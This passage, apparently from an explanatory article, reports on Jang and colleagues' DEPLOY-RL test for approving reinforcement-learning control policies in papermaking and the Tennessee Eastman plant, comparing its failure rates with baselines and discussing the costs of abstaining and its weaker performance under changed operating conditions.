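- Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the process.

With a margin of 2 percentage points, for example, the test would approve a policy with a predicted risk of 2%, abstain at 4% and reject at 7%.

Jang and colleagues compared the test with 14 baselines: four conventional controllers, five learning algorithms and five other tests. The table gives average results for papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman plant.

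| Method | Approved policies that failed | Policies with a definite decision |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Test with an ensemble of neural networks | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| MPC | 18.7% | 93.2% |
| PID | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 97.2% |

The failure rate was 3.7% for papermaking and 5.1% for the Tennessee Eastman plant. Methods that decide on fewer policies can be more selective, so Jang and colleagues also adjusted every method to decide on 85% of policies. DEPLOY-RL then had a failure rate of 4.8%, compared with 7.2% for the next-best method.

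Abstaining accounts for much of this result. Removing that option raised the failure rate from 4.4% to 16.4%. But abstaining meant that the conventional controller had to run 11.4% of episodes. This fallback is a robust MPC, which plans for disturbances and here works with limits tightened by 15%. In papermaking, that would reduce the permitted deviation in moisture from 1.5% to about 1.3%.

Jang and colleagues give no profit figures, so the cost of this caution is unknown. If an approved policy earned 3% more than the fallback, using the fallback in 11.4% of episodes would give up about 0.34% of income, or slightly more than one day's income a year. That would be a small loss in exchange for cutting the failure rate by almost three quarters. But the fallback also carries risk, since robust MPC failed more often than the approved policies in the same comparison.

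These failure rates also measure violations only indirectly. Jang and colleagues score each simulated run on its violations, worst cases and recovery time, and count it as a failure if it scores below 0.8 out of 1, so a run can pass with some violations. The papermaking limits concern the paper's weight and moisture, which affect quality more than safety.

The test fails more often when operating conditions differ from those it was designed for. The failure rate rose to 7.2% when conditions differed by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Continually recalibrating the test reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%, still about twice the original rate.
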